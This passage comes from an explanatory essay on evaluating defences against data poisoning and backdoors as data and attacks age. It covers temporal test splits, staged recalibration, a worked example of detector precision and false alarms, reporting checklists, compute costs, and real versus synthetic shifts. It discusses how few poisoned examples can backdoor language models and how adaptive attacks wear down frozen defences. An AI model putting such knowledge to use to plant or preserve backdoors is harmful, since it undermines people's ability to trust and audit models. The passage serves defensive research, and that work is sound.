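The newer data alone lowered the defence's removal rate by 6 percentage points, and the newer attack alone lowered it by 8. If these effects added up, the defence would remove 82% of the new attack on new data. It removed only 60%, so the two changes together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the classes and the model designs together.

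Nobody could have used WaNet on a model in 2018, but the tester needs this unrealistic combination to measure the effect of the attack by itself. Two or three published attacks can't represent everything that attackers might invent, and they may be the ones researchers found easiest to write about. The tester should therefore choose the attacks by date and type before running the defence, and include an adaptive attack on the frozen defence.

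### Testing at several later dates

A single later test can't distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden one. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how language models age by training a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of three web datasets. They calculated the excess loss

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

where $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on text from year $s$. Subtracting $L(t,t)$ allows for some years' text being harder to predict. If a model trained on 2018 text has a loss of 3.2 on 2022 text, and one trained on 2022 text has a loss of 3.0, the excess loss is 0.2.

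The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the two years. It was also greater when models were trained on older text and tested on newer text than the other way round. A tester therefore can't swap the years, training on 2022 text and testing on 2018 text, and expect the same result. These models had no planted backdoors, so the study supports testing at several dates but doesn't show how quickly a defence would become less effective.

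Yearly tests are a reasonable compromise between detail and effort, but the choice of cut-off could still distort the result. Garg and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, fell much further behind newer models on captions that mentioned COVID-19. A test with a cut-off at the end of 2019 might therefore measure the effect of the pandemic more than ordinary change over time. One way to avoid this is to follow Yao and colleagues, who supplement a fixed cut-off test with one in which the cut-off moves forward and each model is tested on the next few periods. They report both the average and the worst result, which for ASR with a defence in place would be the highest.

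### Recalibrating the defence

The tester records the frozen defence's results before allowing any updates. Recalibration may take little effort and work well, and a developer would probably do it, but combining the results from before and after recalibration would hide how long the defence keeps working without updates.

The tester should make the updates one at a time and report a result after each:

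1. Move the threshold, using recent data.
2. Replace the reference data with newer examples.
3. Retrain the defence using examples of the newer attacks.

If moving the threshold restores detection, the old signal still works. If only retraining on the new attacks helps, a developer would have had no protection until somebody discovered those attacks. The recent reference data may also contain poison, so the tester should repeat the second step with a few poisoned examples in the reference set.

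Some evidence suggests that recent calibration data are useful. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 language models on 12 dated datasets and tried to predict each model's next yearly score. Using only the latest year's score reduced the average error by about a third, compared with averaging all earlier years. The study measured ordinary performance, so applying its result to thresholds for backdoor detectors is a judgement.

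### A worked example of detection

The next example, also invented, concerns a detector that searches the 100 million examples for the 10,000 poisoned ones. If $\pi$ is the poisoned share, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate (the share of clean examples flagged), the detector's precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the recall stays at 95% while the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3% because the newer data contain more unfamiliar images.

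| | Earlier data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples flagged | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Clean examples flagged | 99,990 | 299,970 |
| Precision | 9% | 3% |

The increase of 0.2 percentage points triples the number of false alarms. At ten seconds per flagged example, manual review would grow from about 304 hours to 860. Even 50% precision would require a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 clean examples.

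Security researchers use the term *base-rate fallacy* for the mistake of ignoring how rare attacks are. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) traces the warning in intrusion detection to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson and argues that researchers still don't appreciate how low the false-alarm rate must be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists the fallacy among the field's common pitfalls.

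The developer could discard everything flagged, since even 300,000 examples are only 0.3% of the data, but that might remove most of the pictures of new products.

A recall of 95% may not be good enough either. It leaves 500 poisoned examples in the data, twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor their language models, though the number needed may differ for another model or attack. The tester can't tell from recall alone whether the filter prevented the backdoor, so they have to train a model on the filtered data and measure its ASR.

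### What to report

Readers need enough detail to tell a change in the defence from a change in the test:

- **Poison:** the number of poisoned examples, their share of the data, their dates, and the publication date of each attack.
- **Attack success:** ASR at every date, with and without the defence. For a text trigger, the tester can add what Souly and colleagues call near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but incorrect trigger on which the model behaves normally.
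- **Clean accuracy:** results for both poisoned and never-poisoned models, on a fixed test set and on data from each year. On standard image tests, Garg and colleagues found OpenAI's older CLIP models about as robust as newer ones, but the older models did about 8% worse at matching images and captions from 2021 and 2022.
- **False positives:** the number and rate at each date, with the results of inspecting a sample for accidental backdoors and broken downloads.
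- **Repeated runs:** the result of every run, or at least the average, highest and lowest. Three runs, the number that Souly and colleagues used, are a practical minimum and don't guarantee a reliable estimate.
- **Compute:** separate figures for training the models, running the defence and recalibrating it.

### Cost and smaller models

The full experiment would require a lot of computation. Five years of data, with one clean and four poisoned versions of each year and three random seeds per version, require 75 models. If the defence filters the data before training, the tester must train another 75 models on the filtered data. Huang and colleagues needed about 100 processor-hours to train a CLIP model on 2.3 million images, so 150 such models would take 15,000 processor-hours. With 100 million images per model, the total would be roughly 650,000 processor-hours if processor time grew in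 proportion to the number of images. For comparison, Garg and colleagues cite 240,000 processor-hours for a single large CLIP model.

Updating one model each year would take less compute than training a new one. Garg and colleagues came close to the performance of full retraining with 2.7 times less compute by continuing from the previous model and replaying old data. Li, Armandpour and colleagues report a similar saving of 2.6 times for language models. But a backdoor might fade during the updates or survive because of the replayed data, so the result would depend on the model's history as well as the age of the defence.

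Using small proxy models also saves compute. According to *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), changes in training data generally affect the predictions of small and large models in similar ways, even when the small model is 175 times smaller. Models 370 times smaller were poor proxies. Souly and colleagues give more direct support, because the number of poisoned documents they needed didn't depend on model size. Neither study tested whether a *defence* works equally well on small and large models.

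Small models can also rank datasets wrongly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small language model on two versions of a web dataset, one with more duplicates removed. The version with more duplicates gave better results than the other at one learning rate but worse results at a slightly higher one. A comparison between years could go wrong in the same way if the learning rate happens to suit one year's text.

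Their solution is to train the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this made the small models' ranking agree closely with that of larger, carefully tuned models. However, they ranked datasets by ordinary loss. The learning rate affects how easily a model acquires a backdoor and how long the backdoor lasts, so a very low rate could change the ASR. It would be safer to use several ordinary learning rates and then repeat a few important comparisons on a larger model.

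Shrinking the dataset also changes either the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned examples. If the tester keeps all 10,000 poisoned examples but uses only 1 million examples in total, the rate rises from 0.01% to 1% and detection becomes easier. Keeping the rate at 0.01% leaves only 100 poisoned examples, which may be too few to plant a backdoor. The tester may have to use one small dataset to measure ASR and a much larger one to count false alarms.

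### Real dates or synthetic shifts

An obvious objection to splitting data by date is that many things change at once. Thomas and colleagues found an especially large change in web text in 2017, when the number of websites doubled in one of their datasets and tripled in the other two. Common Crawl had expanded its coverage that year, so part of the change came from the crawler rather than the web. They also found signs of a sharp rise in AI-generated text after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a defence failed on data from 2023, the date alone wouldn't explain why.

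Controlled shifts are much better for identifying causes. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which tests models that predict how vehicles and people will move, splits an existing dataset by one chosen characteristic. The models train on the common cases and are tested on the unusual ones. Because all the examples come from the same dataset, their format and quality stay the same. A tester could do this for backdoors by withholding all photographs taken at night, for example.

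Nguyen and colleagues used both approaches to test TimeGuard, their defence for forecasting models. For the synthetic shifts, they scaled traffic readings up by 10% or 20%, added a constant to them or added a gradual upward trend. All the defences they tested performed slightly worse. They also tested TimeGuard on daily exchange rates from eight countries between 1990 and 2016 and concluded that it remained effective. The synthetic tests show which changes the defence can tolerate, but not whether real traffic would change in those ways. The exchange-rate data contain real changes but cover only 7,588 time steps.

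Yao and colleagues argue that artificial changes, such as altering pictures of digits, don't represent the natural changes that models face. On their datasets, performance was on average 20% lower on later data than on data from the training period. They included only datasets on which performance fell substantially, so this figure doesn't estimate the usual effect of time. They also excluded sudden changes.

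Another weakness of using real dates is that each period happened only once. Testers can repeat training with different random seeds, but they can't see what the 2020 data would have looked like without the pandemic. They can repeat synthetic shifts at different strengths, which allows much firmer conclusions about cause and effect.

It is better to use real dates to find out whether a defence declines, and controlled comparisons to find out why. If a defence does worse on data from 2017 than on data from 2016, the tester can repeat the comparison using only websites that appear in both years. A much smaller decline would suggest that the wider crawl was responsible. If the decline stays the same, the tester can match the two years by topic or image style instead. Each comparison leaves less of the decline unexplained, but it can rule out only the causes the tester thought to check.
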